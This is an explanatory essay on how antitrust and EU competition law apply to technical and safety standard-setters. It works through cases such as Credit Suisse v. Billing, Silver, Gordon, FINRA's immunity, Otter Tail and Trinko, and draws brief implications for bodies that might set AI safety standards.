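# Competition law and expert regulators: how far antitrust constrains technical standard-setting, and what follows for AI safety standards

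## What competition law forbids and who sets technical standards

Competition law, called antitrust in the United States, forbids abuse of market power and agreements that restrain trade. A technical standard is a requirement that a product, firm or method must meet before a market accepts it, such as the load a ladder must bear or the thickness of a ship's hull. Competition law can apply to these standards because keeping dangerous products off the market also excludes their makers. A maker who thinks the technical judgement was mistaken or rigged may go to a court or competition authority, and the standard-setter then has to defend an engineering or medical decision under a statute about trade.

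Disputes of this kind have arisen in finance, telecommunications, engineering, medicine and transport. They bear on AI because a body that decides which AI systems are safe enough to release would also shut some developers out, at least for a time. Its legal risk under competition law would depend largely on what sort of body it is and who gave it its power.

### The prohibitions

The U.S. Congress passed the *Sherman Act*, the main American antitrust statute, in 1890. Section 1 makes illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce" among the states or with foreign nations. Section 2 makes it illegal to monopolize any part of that trade, or to attempt or conspire to do so. Section 1 requires at least two parties, but a single firm can violate section 2. Violations are felonies, with fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and up to $1 million and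 ten years in prison for an individual, though in practice prosecutors reserve criminal charges for price-fixing and similar conduct. Disputes over standards are civil cases, usually brought under section 1 because a standards committee is often a group of competitors deciding together what the market should accept.

The Supreme Court held in *Standard Oil v. United States* (1911) that section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids only unreasonable restraints, since every contract restrains the people who sign it and a literal reading would outlaw most commerce. Under the per se rule, courts condemn certain agreements between competitors, chiefly those that fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers, without weighing their effects, so it is no defence that the prices were fair. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, under which courts weigh an agreement's harms to competition against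 its benefits to competition. The plaintiff has to show harm in some market. The defendant can answer with a benefit, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have produced the same benefit.

Courts judge most standard-setting under the rule of reason, because a common standard can help buyers compare products and help new firms make parts that fit. But in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for an engineers' ban on competitive bidding. The test concerns effects on competition, so a trade group cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. A standard-setter therefore has a stronger defense if it argues that a reliable safety standard improves the market, because buyers want safe products and often cannot test for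 safety themselves.

Private plaintiffs bring most American antitrust cases, and the law gives them a financial incentive to do so. Under the U.S. Code's *Suits by persons injured* (2024), which descends from section 7 of the original Sherman Act, anyone whose business or property is harmed by an antitrust violation recovers three times the proven loss (treble damages), plus costs and a reasonable attorney's fee. The section does not award fees to defendants who win. In the law-review article *The Treble Damage Bonanza*, Clark listed the usual purposes of treble damages as compensation, prevention and helping the government find violators, but thought that private suits had hardly served the last of these, because plaintiffs generally waited for the government to win before suing.

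In 2004 Congress limited the antitrust liability of standards development organizations. An organization that follows open and balanced procedures and files a notice with the federal antitrust agencies is liable only for actual damages, and courts must judge its standards work under the rule of reason. These protections do not extend to the companies that sit on its committees.

European Union law covers similar conduct in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The article prohibits agreements between undertakings, decisions by associations of undertakings and concerted practices that may affect trade between member states and whose object or effect is to prevent, restrict or distort competition. An undertaking is any entity engaged in economic activity. The article's examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development,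 or investment", and a manufacturer disadvantaged by a safety rule could describe most safety rules that way. A prohibited agreement is void. Article 101(3) allows an exemption on four conditions: the agreement improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, consumers get a fair share of the benefit, every restriction is indispensable, and the parties do not gain the power to eliminate competition in a substantial part of the products. Calling a standard voluntary does not take it outside the article. According to a chart in Oxford University Press' *EU competition law*, which relies on the Court of Justice's *IAZ* judgment, an association's non-binding recommendation can be a "decision" if members normally comply with it.

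Article 102 (European Union, 2016) prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, and its examples again include limiting "technical development to the prejudice of consumers". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted on 3 September 2026, explain that a firm may lawfully become dominant on its merits but then has a "special responsibility" not to distort competition. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026), the guidelines treat dominance as generally unlikely below a market share of 40 per cent. A certifier whose mark every buyer demands could have a far larger share. Under the guidelines, a firm can defend its conduct by showing that it was objectively necessary or that its efficiencies outweigh the harm. The guidelines also confirm that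 Article 102 may apply to conduct that other European or national rules already regulate, so a dominant firm cannot assume that obeying its sector's regulator is enough. Courts may disagree with the Commission on any of these points.

### How a safety standard excludes rivals

Suppose a committee of toolmakers is considering whether to require every table saw to stop its blade as soon as it touches skin. Some firm gains whichever way the committee decides. If it adopts the requirement, fewer carpenters lose fingers, the cheapest saws disappear, and the company that owns the patents on the braking mechanism can charge its rivals for a licence or refuse them one. If it rejects the requirement, the makers of ordinary saws keep their market, and the patent owner has to persuade customers to pay more for a feature that no standard requires.

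A standard's wording also affects competition. A requirement that names the braking mechanism excludes every other solution, whereas a limit on how deep the blade may cut in a test lets engineers choose how to meet it. But compliance with a limit can be hard to measure, and a committee may have honest reasons for naming the mechanism, so a court can infer little from the exclusion alone. To tell whether the committee followed the evidence or its members' commercial interests, the court would need to know how many injuries the brake prevents, how often it fails and what it costs, which are the questions judges are least trained to answer.

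### Agencies, supervised bodies and private bodies

Standard-setters fall into three kinds. A government agency, such as the Food and Drug Administration when it reviews a new medicine, has statutory power to keep a product off the market. A private body under government supervision writes and enforces rules for its own industry while an agency oversees it. American stock exchanges, which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises, are the typical example. A purely private body, such as an engineering society, publishes a voluntary code, which can become as hard to avoid as a statute once buyers, insurers or legislatures adopt it.

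Antitrust law treats these bodies very differently. In the United States, the difference begins with the word "person", because the Sherman Act imposes liability on any "person". In *United States v. Cooper Corporation* (1941), the federal government sought treble damages from suppliers it accused of fixing the prices of goods it bought. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government could not sue for them. The Act then allowed "any person" to sue "any other person or corporation", and the Justices found it "hardly credible" that Congress had used "person" in two senses in the same sentence. If the United States were a person who could sue, others could also sue it for treble damages, and the Court did not believe Congress had meant that. Congress later gave the government its own right to sue, but in a separate section that left the definition of "person" unchanged.

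Unlike *Cooper*, *Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004) involved a claim against the government. Flamingo made mail sacks for the Postal Service until it lost the contract, then sued, claiming that the Service was trying to monopolize their production. Congress had waived the Service's general immunity from suit by giving it power "to sue and be sued", but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the Sherman Act still did not apply to it, because an "independent establishment of the executive branch" is part of the United States and so not a separate antitrust person. The Court added that the Service seeks no profit and cannot set postal rates by itself.

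*Flamingo* leaves open whether the Act's definition of "person", which includes corporations, would cover the Postal Service if Congress had made it a government corporation. Congress can also change the answer, as it did in 2006 when it exposed the Postal Service to antitrust suits over products outside its letter monopoly. The Act treats state governments differently from the federal government. In *Georgia v. Evans* (1942) the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state is a "person" entitled to sue for treble damages, and *Flamingo* confirms that the Act's prohibitions bind state bodies.

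A federal agency instead faces judicial review, in which a court checks whether the decision was lawful, rational and fairly made but does not decide it afresh. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a firm can ask a federal court to set aside a rule as arbitrary or capricious. If the firm succeeds, the agency must reconsider the rule but does not owe the firm treble damages. European law reaches a similar result by classifying bodies according to function. A public authority is not an undertaking when it exercises official powers, because it is not then engaged in economic activity.

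Antitrust mostly applies to the private parties around the regulator, such as companies that draft a code for an agency to adopt, an exchange that disciplines its members, or rivals who agree to boycott whoever fails a test. The Federal Trade Commission's *Is There Life After Trinko and Credit Suisse?* (2010), testimony to Congress from one of the two federal antitrust agencies, describes an early example, *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). The Exchange had ordered its members to cut off wire services to nonmember securities dealers, and argued that its role under the securities laws protected it from antitrust claims. The Supreme Court agreed that those laws permitted some self-regulation that antitrust would otherwise forbid, but held that they did not cover this boycott and let the dealers sue.

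### Ways out of antitrust law

Private conduct can escape American antitrust law by four main routes.

- Express exemption: Congress writes into a statute that antitrust law does not apply to certain conduct.
- Implied preclusion: a court finds that a federal regulatory scheme displaces antitrust law although Congress did not say so.
- State-action immunity: federal antitrust law does not reach a restraint that a US state has adopted as its own policy.
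- Petitioning immunity: competitors may jointly ask government for a law or a decision, even one that would hurt their rivals.

Lawyers call petitioning immunity *Noerr* immunity, after *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), in which truckers sued railroads over a publicity campaign for laws unfavourable to trucking. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not cover efforts to influence the passage or enforcement of laws, whatever the motive, and later decisions extended the protection to petitions before agencies and courts. Sham petitions are not protected, as when a firm files baseless objections to tie up a rival in proceedings without caring about the result. The immunity covers only the petitioning itself and harm caused by the government's response. Firms that jointly urge a regulator to ban a product are immune, but if they also agree not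 to buy it in the meantime, that agreement can still be challenged under antitrust law.

Such routes may rarely be needed. Representative Hank Johnson, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee hearing *Is There Life After Trinko and Credit Suisse?* (2010), said that regulators may care about safety or other goals besides competition, but that obeying regulation would rarely mean breaking antitrust law, or the reverse.

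### The chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when a standard-setter avoids sound technical decisions because it fears being sued or investigated. Treble damages make this fear reasonable. Suppose a non-profit body expects a new safety rule to cost one manufacturer $20 million, and puts the chance that a court would wrongly find the rule unlawful at 5 per cent. Its expected liability is 0.05 × 3 × $20 million, or $3 million, excluding legal fees. Because the safety benefit goes to the public, the body may drop the rule even if it is worth many times $3 million to everyone else. If the rule were instead designed to shut out the manufacturer, and the body had a 60 per cent chance of losing in court, its expected liability would be $36 million. The threat of liability therefore deters bad rules more than good ones only to the extent that courts can distinguish between them.

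The Supreme Court has also worried that suits against regulated firms before "nonexpert judges and nonexpert juries" would produce errors that discourage useful conduct. In its 2010 testimony, the Federal Trade Commission accepted that treble damages and class actions could make mistaken liability especially costly in private cases. It argued that the worry did not apply to public enforcers, because they gain no money from winning and can keep their investigations narrow. The Commission was defending its own powers, and it conceded that its procedures are "not costless". The cost of answering any investigation may be enough to frighten a volunteer committee.

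A legal threat may have had a chilling effect if the standard-setter withdraws, delays or weakens a rule, or if its experts resign. These events are weak evidence on their own, because committees also drop rules when the data change or funding runs out. The case is stronger if minutes, letters or testimony connect the retreat to the threat, if the retreat followed the threat while the technical evidence stayed the same, and if comparable, unthreatened bodies kept a similar rule. A settlement that leaves the text of the standard intact is weak evidence of a chilling effect.

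Abandoning a rule also counts as a chilling effect only if the rule was a good one. When fear of a lawsuit stops a group of established firms from writing a test that only their own products can pass, the law is working as intended. Calling that a chilling effect assumes that the test was technically justified. Some reactions are neither good nor bad deterrence. For example, a body may keep its standard but become more careful by tightening its conflict-of-interest rules. Reported cases tend to understate how often committees hold back, because they come mostly from bodies that went ahead, and rules that a committee never dared to propose leave no record.

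Five questions apply to every case. The first is who set the standard, which determines whether antitrust can reach the decision. The second is who challenged it, because a competitor seeking treble damages and a public authority seeking a change of practice want different things. The third is whether competition law applied. This is often the only issue litigated, since an immunity can end a suit before the court considers the merits of the standard. The fourth, for cases that go further, is how closely the court or authority examined the technical judgement, as opposed to the procedure that produced it. The fifth is what the standard-setter did next. This is the evidence of any chilling effect, and it is usually missing from the judgment because it comes after the ruling.

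## Share underwriting: when regulation displaces antitrust suits

Between March 1997 and December 2000, Wall Street banks sold the first public shares of several hundred technology companies. Sixty investors later sued ten leading banks under the antitrust laws, accusing them of conspiring to make buyers pay extra for those shares. In *Credit Suisse Securities (USA) LLC v. Billing* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court ended the suits without deciding whether the banks had conspired. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American securities markets, already policed such sales. The ruling is the leading modern example of implied preclusion, and it rests largely on the Court's view that antitrust judges and juries would make mistakes serious enough to harm those markets.

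### What the banks allegedly did

When a company first sells shares to the public (an initial public offering, or IPO), several banks usually form a syndicate. The syndicate buys all the new shares at a discount, which is its commission, and resells them at one fixed price. The banks settle on that price through book building, in which they meet with investors (a road show) and ask how many shares each would buy, at what price, and how long they would keep them. In most industries, competitors who agreed on a price this way would break the law, but the SEC considers joint underwriting essential to a successful offering.

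Demand for new technology shares was high, and the banks decided who received them. The investors alleged that the banks had agreed to sell shares only to buyers who accepted further conditions. Some buyers allegedly had to promise to buy more of the same shares later at rising prices (laddering), while others had to buy less attractive securities (tying) or pay unusually high commissions on later trades. The investors claimed that these conditions had inflated share prices, and they sued in January 2002 under section 1 of the Sherman Act, state antitrust laws and a federal law against commercial bribery.

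The SEC disapproved of much of this conduct but allowed banks to do things that look very similar. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), an SEC-supervised self-regulatory organization for brokers, had proposed a rule that would also have prohibited some conduct while allowing similar conduct.

| Subject | Forbidden | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Later purchases of the same shares | Asking customers, before the sale is complete, what orders they will place immediately afterwards | Asking what holding a customer wants in, say, three to six months, and at what prices they might build it up |
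| Payment for receiving shares | Demanding anything beyond the stated price, such as the purchase of another security | Favouring a customer who separately hired the bank for other services at a price that was not excessive |
| Commissions (NASD's proposed rule) | Withholding shares to obtain pay that is excessive for the services provided | Letting customers compete for shares by paying the bank more |

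The SEC published the statements behind the first two rows in 2004 and 2005, several years after the disputed sales. The fine distinctions the Court relied on therefore came partly from the SEC's later explanations of its rules.

### From private telephone wires to mutual funds

The securities statutes do not mention antitrust, so courts have had to decide how the two fit together. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court began with a strong presumption that antitrust law still applies. Harold Silver's two small Dallas firms depended on private telephone wires to the Exchange's members for quick price quotations. The Exchange had the wires disconnected in February 1959, and its officials refused to tell Silver why, though he wrote, telephoned and travelled to New York to ask.

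Cutting off the wires to Silver's firms would have been a per se illegal boycott outside a regulated industry. The Court accepted that the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let the Exchange make rules on its members' dealings with outsiders, but held that the Act displaced antitrust only as far as necessary to make the Act work. The SEC had no power to review how an exchange applied its rules to a particular firm, so nothing in the regulatory scheme checked whether the Exchange was abusing them. The Exchange lost because it had given Silver no notice and no hearing. The Court could rule on that procedural ground without deciding whether his firms deserved to lose their wires, and without any knowledge of securities trading.

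In a footnote to *Silver*, the Court left an opening for regulated bodies, writing that "a different case would arise" if the SEC could review the particular decision (Kling 2011, *Securities Regulation in the Shadow of the Antitrust Laws*). That case came twelve years later in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange, Inc.* (1975). Brokers on the Exchange had charged fixed minimum commissions since 1792. Richard Gordon, suing on behalf of small investors, called this price-fixing and asked for $1.5 billion in treble damages.

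In *Gordon*, unlike in *Silver*, the SEC had explicit power over the disputed practice. The 1934 Act let it change exchange rules on "reasonable rates of commission". It began a study of the rates in 1958, pressed for specific changes from 1968 and required the exchanges to abolish fixed rates as of 1 May 1975. Eight weeks after that date, the Supreme Court unanimously held that antitrust law did not apply. The two bodies of law plainly conflicted over past commissions, which the SEC had allowed and antitrust law forbade. Both now seemed to prohibit most future price-fixing, but the Court still refused an injunction against it because the SEC had power to bring fixed rates back. The Justice Department had supported Gordon and the SEC had supported the exchanges, a split that would recur in *Credit Suisse*.

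Justice Stewart, joined by Justice Brennan, agreed with the result but warned that antitrust law does not give way simply because an agency has jurisdiction over a defendant. *United States v. National Association of Securities Dealers* (*NASD*, 1975), decided the same day, tested how much more the Court required. The Justice Department had accused mutual fund companies and brokers of fixing the prices at which brokers resold fund shares, and of stopping brokers from trading the shares among themselves. The SEC had written no rules on some of these restrictions, but the Court still found them immune. It treated the SEC's acceptance of them for more than three decades as an informed judgement that they were appropriate. Kling noted that the SEC had recently asked the association to prohibit agreements on resale prices, so the Court granted immunity to a practice that the regulator by then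 apparently disliked. Because the government was the plaintiff, *NASD* also shows that implied preclusion can stop public enforcers as well as private plaintiffs.

### The four conditions for clear incompatibility

In *Credit Suisse*, Justice Breyer wrote for six Justices that securities law precludes an antitrust claim when the two are "clearly incompatible". He drew four conditions from *Gordon* and *NASD*:

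- Authority: the regulator has legal power to supervise the conduct.
- Use: the regulator actually exercises that power.
- Conflict: applying both bodies of law risks giving firms conflicting instructions or standards.
- Core activity: the conduct lies squarely within the area that the regulatory statute was meant to govern.

The Court had little difficulty with three of these. The SEC had authority because it could regulate what banks told investors during a road show and prohibit deceptive or manipulative practices. It had used that authority to write detailed rules on the subject and bring cases against banks that broke them. IPOs were a core activity because they are how new companies raise money from the public.

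The hard question was whether antitrust suits conflicted with securities regulation. The SEC disapproved of laddering and tying, and the Court assumed for the sake of argument that it always would. The investors argued that two laws could not conflict when both forbade the same conduct. The Court replied that the suits would still interfere with securities regulation, because antitrust courts could not reliably limit liability to conduct that the SEC prohibited.

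### Why the Court distrusted judges and juries

Suppose a bank asks an investor how long she plans to keep her shares and at what price she might buy more, and she mentions both her immediate and her long-term plans. A plaintiff could offer the conversation as evidence of laddering, while the bank could offer it as evidence that it was looking for long-term shareholders, which the SEC encourages. Someone unfamiliar with how syndicates work would find it hard to tell which account is right.

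The Court added that some of the lines are matters of degree. Whether a commission is unlawful depends on whether it is excessive for the services the bank provided and whether the SEC is likely to go on forbidding it. The Justices thought only the SEC could judge this with confidence. Antitrust plaintiffs, however, could sue in dozens of courts across the country, where different non-expert judges and juries would reach different answers on similar facts.

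Banks facing treble damages would stop asking permitted questions as well as forbidden ones, and the pricing of new shares would suffer. The SEC had likewise warned the trial court that antitrust suits would deter lawful joint activities of great importance to the economy.

The Court saw little need for antitrust suits. The SEC enforced its rules, investors could recover damages under securities law, and Congress had told the SEC to consider competition when making rules. The Court also worried that plaintiffs would use antitrust suits to get around the stricter procedural requirements Congress had imposed on securities suits in the 1990s.

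Investors who sue under securities law also appear before non-expert judges and juries, and the Court itself observed that some had already done so over virtually identical conduct. If a jury can tell lawful from unlawful laddering in a securities case, its lack of expertise cannot by itself explain why it could not do so in an antitrust case. Securities cases do differ in that the judge applies the SEC's own rules, damages are not trebled, and weak claims are easier to dismiss early. These differences support the Court's result, but they concern the rules and the penalty more than the competence of judges and juries. The securities suits over IPOs from the same period settled for $586 million in 2009, so investors did have a real alternative remedy.

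The evidence for a chilling effect was also thin. The Court cited a legal scholar's prediction that juries would be inconsistent. It cited no measured error rate and no bank that had changed a lawful practice out of fear, although the antitrust suits had been pending since 2002. It relied on the SEC's forecast, but a regulator, though it knows its industry well, also has an interest in being the only body that governs that industry.

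The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Supreme Court, had proposed a compromise between the SEC, which wanted complete preclusion, and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which wanted none. The trial court would ask whether the forbidden conduct could in practice be separated from the permitted conduct, and would dismiss the suit only if it could not. The Court rejected this because judges lacked the expertise to answer that question. It left open whether banks that simply divided the market among themselves would be immune, since such an agreement would be much further from ordinary underwriting.

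### Objections from the bench and the critics

Justice Thomas, the only dissenter, would have decided the case on the savings clauses in the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which preserve "any and all" other rights and remedies. The Sherman Act had been in force for more than forty years when Congress passed the two acts, so he thought Congress must have meant to keep antitrust remedies too. Breyer replied that the government had made this argument in *Gordon*, that the Court must have rejected it to find immunity there, and that the investors had not raised it in the lower courts. Thomas pointed out that none of the earlier opinions had discussed the clauses.

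Thomas has the stronger textual argument, and Breyer's answer depends on precedent. If Thomas had prevailed, it would not have mattered how well juries could handle these cases, because a court cannot ignore a remedy that Congress expressly kept merely because it expects mistakes. In practice, the majority's position means that a general savings clause in the securities statutes does not preserve antitrust suits, while a clause that names the antitrust laws does. The telephone statute at issue in *Trinko* (2004) had a clause that named them.

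Justice Stevens agreed that the banks should win, but he would have ruled for them under antitrust law itself. He regarded a syndicate as a joint venture that helps competition by raising capital and spreading risk. He also thought the banks could not restrain trade through the terms of IPOs, because new shares compete with a vast number of other securities once they are trading. In his view, if the banks had cheated anyone, it was the companies that hired them. Stevens objected to letting the cost of litigation or the risk of judicial error influence the answer to a legal question.

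His approach shows that a judge can sometimes dispose of a technical case early without displacing antitrust law, but it depends on the defendants having no market power. A body whose approval every seller needs could not rely on the same argument and would have to defend its decision under the rule of reason.

Other critics accept that juries make mistakes but doubt that the SEC is a good substitute. *Financial Regulation in the (Receding) Shadow of Antitrust* (Weinstein 2019) collects their arguments. David Meyer, then a senior official in the Antitrust Division, complained in 2007 that the Court had weighed the risk that antitrust courts would condemn useful conduct but ignored the risk that the SEC would overlook harmful conduct. Howard Shelanski, who had delivered the Federal Trade Commission's testimony on the case in 2010, objected that the ruling bars suits fully consistent with securities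 law whenever the challenged conduct resembles lawful conduct, and gives little guidance on how close the resemblance must be.

Weinstein, who had worked in the Antitrust Division, reported that it typically had between 340 and 400 lawyers and about 50 economists working on competition. Neither the SEC nor the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and many other derivatives, had a dedicated competition unit, and neither created one after *Credit Suisse* made them more responsible for competition. In 2018 SEC commissioner Robert Jackson said that the agency rarely raised competition when making rules. In the IPO case, the SEC had told the trial court that Congress had instructed it to consider competition but not to treat it as paramount. The Supreme Court treated that instruction as a reason why antitrust suits were less necessary, although a duty to consider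 competition is a weaker safeguard than a staff that looks for cartels.

Kling defended the ruling by arguing that, without it, the SEC might stop drawing careful lines between permitted and forbidden conduct. If antitrust courts could punish banks for conduct close to a line, the SEC might instead approve whole practices, since its express approval would protect the banks. With broad immunity, the SEC could forbid the harmful part of a practice and allow the rest, so Kling concluded that immunity might even produce more enforcement against anticompetitive conduct. This reasoning is plausible for a regulator that wants to draw such lines, but it does not apply to an inattentive one.

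### How lower courts have used the ruling

Many antitrust lawyers expected *Credit Suisse* to weaken antitrust law in every regulated industry. Weinstein tested this by searching a legal database for decisions citing the case in the decade or so after June 2007. He found 26 in which a defendant had relied on it to claim immunity. Courts granted immunity in five, two of which were the trial and appeal rulings in a single dispute.

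Three of the four disputes in which regulation defeated the antitrust claim involved finance. In one, investors accused brokers of fixing the fees they charged for lending shares to short sellers, who sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The SEC allowed brokers to discuss the availability and price of such shares, so liability might have deterred conversations that the regulator permitted. In another, the City of Baltimore claimed that banks had conspired to stop supporting auctions of certain bonds. On one day in February 2008, 87 per cent of these auctions failed. The SEC had let banks manage the auctions jointly and was investigating the collapse. The third concerned Chicago Board of Trade rules for moving contracts between clearinghouses, the institutions that stand between buyer and seller and guarantee each trade. The CFTC had formally approved the rules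 despite their possible effects on competition, and the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the exchange's win in 2020. The fourth dispute involved a California county's Medicaid plan, and the court found that a section of the Social Security Act conflicted directly with the Sherman Act.

Courts refused immunity in cases about natural gas, air travel across the Pacific and horse racing. In one of the gas cases, the judge saw no need for line-drawing that requires a regulator's expertise. The need for such line-drawing seems to be the main reason finance differs. Securities regulators allow and sometimes encourage competitors to act together, and they supervise the details, so a lawsuit over an unlawful agreement can easily catch a lawful one. Most other regulators do not ask rivals to cooperate on prices. Judges also noted that the doctrine had developed in securities cases and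 were reluctant to extend it to other industries.

Even in finance, defendants often failed to show that regulation had displaced antitrust law. Courts allowed suits over private equity buyouts that the securities laws did not cover, and over rigged bids for municipal derivatives, where the tax authority had limited power and had referred some allegations to the Antitrust Division. In a case about credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a borrower's failure to pay, investors claimed that large banks had blocked a new electronic exchange to protect their profits. The banks argued that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 had displaced antitrust law. The judge disagreed because the Act has a savings clause that names the antitrust laws, and the parties later settled for nearly $2 billion. Weinstein observed that lawful and unlawful conduct are probably no easier to tell apart in derivatives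 than in IPOs, so the different result came from the wording of the statute.

Weinstein acknowledged that his count cannot measure the suits that plaintiffs never filed because they expected to lose. But it shows that a regulator's mere existence rarely protects a defendant. Defendants had the strongest case when the regulator had specifically decided to allow what they did.

### FINRA's protection

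The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) succeeded NASD in 2007, when NASD combined with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It is a private non-profit corporation that examines American brokers, writes rules for them, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Most firms that trade securities for the public must belong to it, so its decisions can end a business, much as the Exchange's order harmed Silver's firms.

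Congress has given FINRA no general exemption from antitrust law, so FINRA must rely on implied preclusion. Its case for preclusion is much stronger than the Exchange's was in 1963. The SEC must approve most of its rules before they take effect, and the Exchange Act requires that those rules not burden competition unnecessarily. A broker whom FINRA disciplines can appeal within the organization, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court of appeals. The Supreme Court allowed the suit in *Silver* because there was no such review, and barred the suits in *Gordon* and *NASD* because there was, so an antitrust suit over an approved rule or an ordinary disciplinary decision would probably fail. A suit would be more likely to succeed if it challenged a commercial venture by FINRA outside the SEC's supervision, or a private agreement among member firms that no FINRA rule required.

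FINRA has a second protection that does not depend on any conflict with antitrust law. Federal courts give self-regulatory organizations such as FINRA absolute immunity from private damages claims when they perform regulatory functions, because they are doing work the SEC would otherwise do with the government's own immunity. The immunity covers many kinds of claims, and alleging a bad motive does not defeat it. In *Standard Investment Chartered v. NASD* (2011), a brokerage claimed that NASD had misled its members about how much it could pay them as part of the merger that created FINRA. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held NASD immune because the members were voting on bylaw changes closely tied to its regulatory role.

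The immunity covers the organization only when it acts as a regulator, not when it acts as a business. In *Weissman v. NASD* (2007), the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit let an investor sue NASD over advertisements promoting the shares of WorldCom, a telephone company that collapsed after an accounting fraud, because the advertising served NASD's commercial interests and was not part of regulating brokers. Despite the immunity, the SEC can still reverse FINRA's decisions and penalize FINRA itself.

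FINRA's power to act before the SEC has reviewed its decision is less secure. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage until the SEC had reviewed the case. The court thought the firm would probably succeed in arguing that the Constitution does not let a private body expel a firm without government review.

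## Telephone networks: the American and European answers

A telephone company that owns the wires into people's homes usually has to let rivals use them, because a second set of wires would cost too much to build. Regulators set the terms of access and often the price. American and European courts have had to decide what competition law adds when the company treats those rivals badly, and reached nearly opposite answers. The plaintiffs and authorities in these cases pursued the telephone company, not its regulator. The cases bear on technical standards because a firm that follows a regulator's rules needs to know whether a competition authority can still punish it.

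### Otter Tail and the break-up of AT&T

American courts used to apply antitrust law to regulated utilities fairly readily. In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to an electricity company that supplied homes in 465 of the 510 towns in its market in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When Otter Tail's franchises expired in Elbow Lake, Minnesota, and Hankinson, North Dakota, the residents voted to run their own systems. The towns needed to buy power in bulk, which only Otter Tail's lines could deliver. The company refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry ("wheel") power that other suppliers were willing to sell them. Elbow Lake built its own generating plant, while Hankinson renewed Otter Tail's franchise.

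Otter Tail argued that the matter belonged to the Federal Power Commission, which could order electricity companies to connect their lines. The Court disagreed by four votes to three. The Commission decided such requests according to the public interest, and competition was only one consideration. It had no power to order wheeling, because Congress had dropped a provision for it from the bill that became the Federal Power Act of 1935. The majority inferred that Congress had left wheeling to ordinary business dealings, which antitrust law governs. Justice Stewart, dissenting on this point, thought Congress had dropped the provision so that utilities could decide for themselves whether to share their lines. He added that each town would have a single electricity supplier whoever won.

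The Commission asked the Court to reverse the ruling against Otter Tail, even though the trial court's order left rates and terms subject to the Commission's approval. Otter Tail had also raised a technical objection, supported by an "erosion study" predicting that compulsory sharing would undermine its system. The trial court found that the evidence did not support such pessimism, and the Supreme Court accepted that finding. The Supreme Court left open the harder question of what should happen if the Commission refused a connection and an antitrust court then ordered it.

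The Justice Department took a similar approach to AT&T, a much larger company that owned most of the country's local telephone networks, the dominant long-distance service and the factories that made its equipment. In 1974 the department sued under section 2 of the Sherman Act, alleging that AT&T used the local networks to obstruct rivals in long-distance calls and equipment. AT&T answered that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) already regulated these matters. Judge Harold Greene rejected that defence, and two former heads of the FCC bureau responsible for AT&T testified that the agency had never been able to enforce the law effectively against the company.

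AT&T settled in January 1982 and gave up its local networks on 1 January 1984. Seven regional companies took over the networks, and the settlement required these companies to offer every long-distance carrier connections equal to AT&T's. Spulber and Yoo (2007), in *Mandating Access to Telecom and the Internet*, called this equal access duty the most dramatic demonstration of antitrust's role in telecommunications policy. Greene supervised the settlement until Congress replaced it with the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

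### Verizon's unfilled orders

The 1996 Act required each established local company to lease parts of its network to new competitors on "just, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory" terms. The FCC interpreted this to mean prices based on long-run incremental cost, roughly the cost of supplying the extra capacity. A local company could enter the long-distance market, which the AT&T settlement had closed to it, only after meeting a 14-item checklist that included these sharing duties. The local company in New York was NYNEX, one of the seven regional companies and later part of Verizon.

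Verizon also had to share its ordering system. Rivals sent Verizon an electronic order for each new customer, and Verizon confirmed each step as it connected the customer. In late 1999 rivals complained that many of their orders were going unfilled, and the FCC and New York's Public Service Commission investigated. Verizon paid $3 million to the U.S. Treasury under a settlement with the FCC, and the state commission's orders made it liable to its rivals for $10 million. Verizon also had to report its performance weekly to the FCC and daily to the state. By July 2000 the FCC had ended its settlement and the state had lifted its extra reporting requirements.

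The day after Verizon settled with the FCC, a New York law firm that bought local service from AT&T, by then a Verizon rival, brought a class action. The firm alleged that Verizon had filled rivals' orders late or not at all to discourage customers from switching, and sought treble damages under section 2. In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim.

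Justice Scalia's opinion first addressed whether the 1996 Act gave Verizon immunity from antitrust law. The Act was detailed enough to be "a good candidate" for immunity, but Verizon had none because Congress had included a savings clause stating that nothing in the Act should "modify, impair, or supersede" the antitrust laws. The Court read the clause as preserving every claim that met established antitrust standards, but also as stopping the Act from creating new claims that went beyond those standards. Verizon's breach of its duty to share was therefore not in itself an antitrust violation, and the law firm had to show that refusing to help a rival was unlawful under existing section 2 standards.

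Section 2 generally lets even a monopolist choose its customers. The Court reasoned that forced sharing may discourage both the monopolist and its rivals from building networks, makes courts set prices, and brings competitors together to negotiate, which can help them collude. The main exception came from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three ski mountains had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of a fourth, then cancelled it and refused to sell tickets to the other owner even at the full retail price. The company's willingness to give up profitable sales suggested that it wanted to eliminate its rival.

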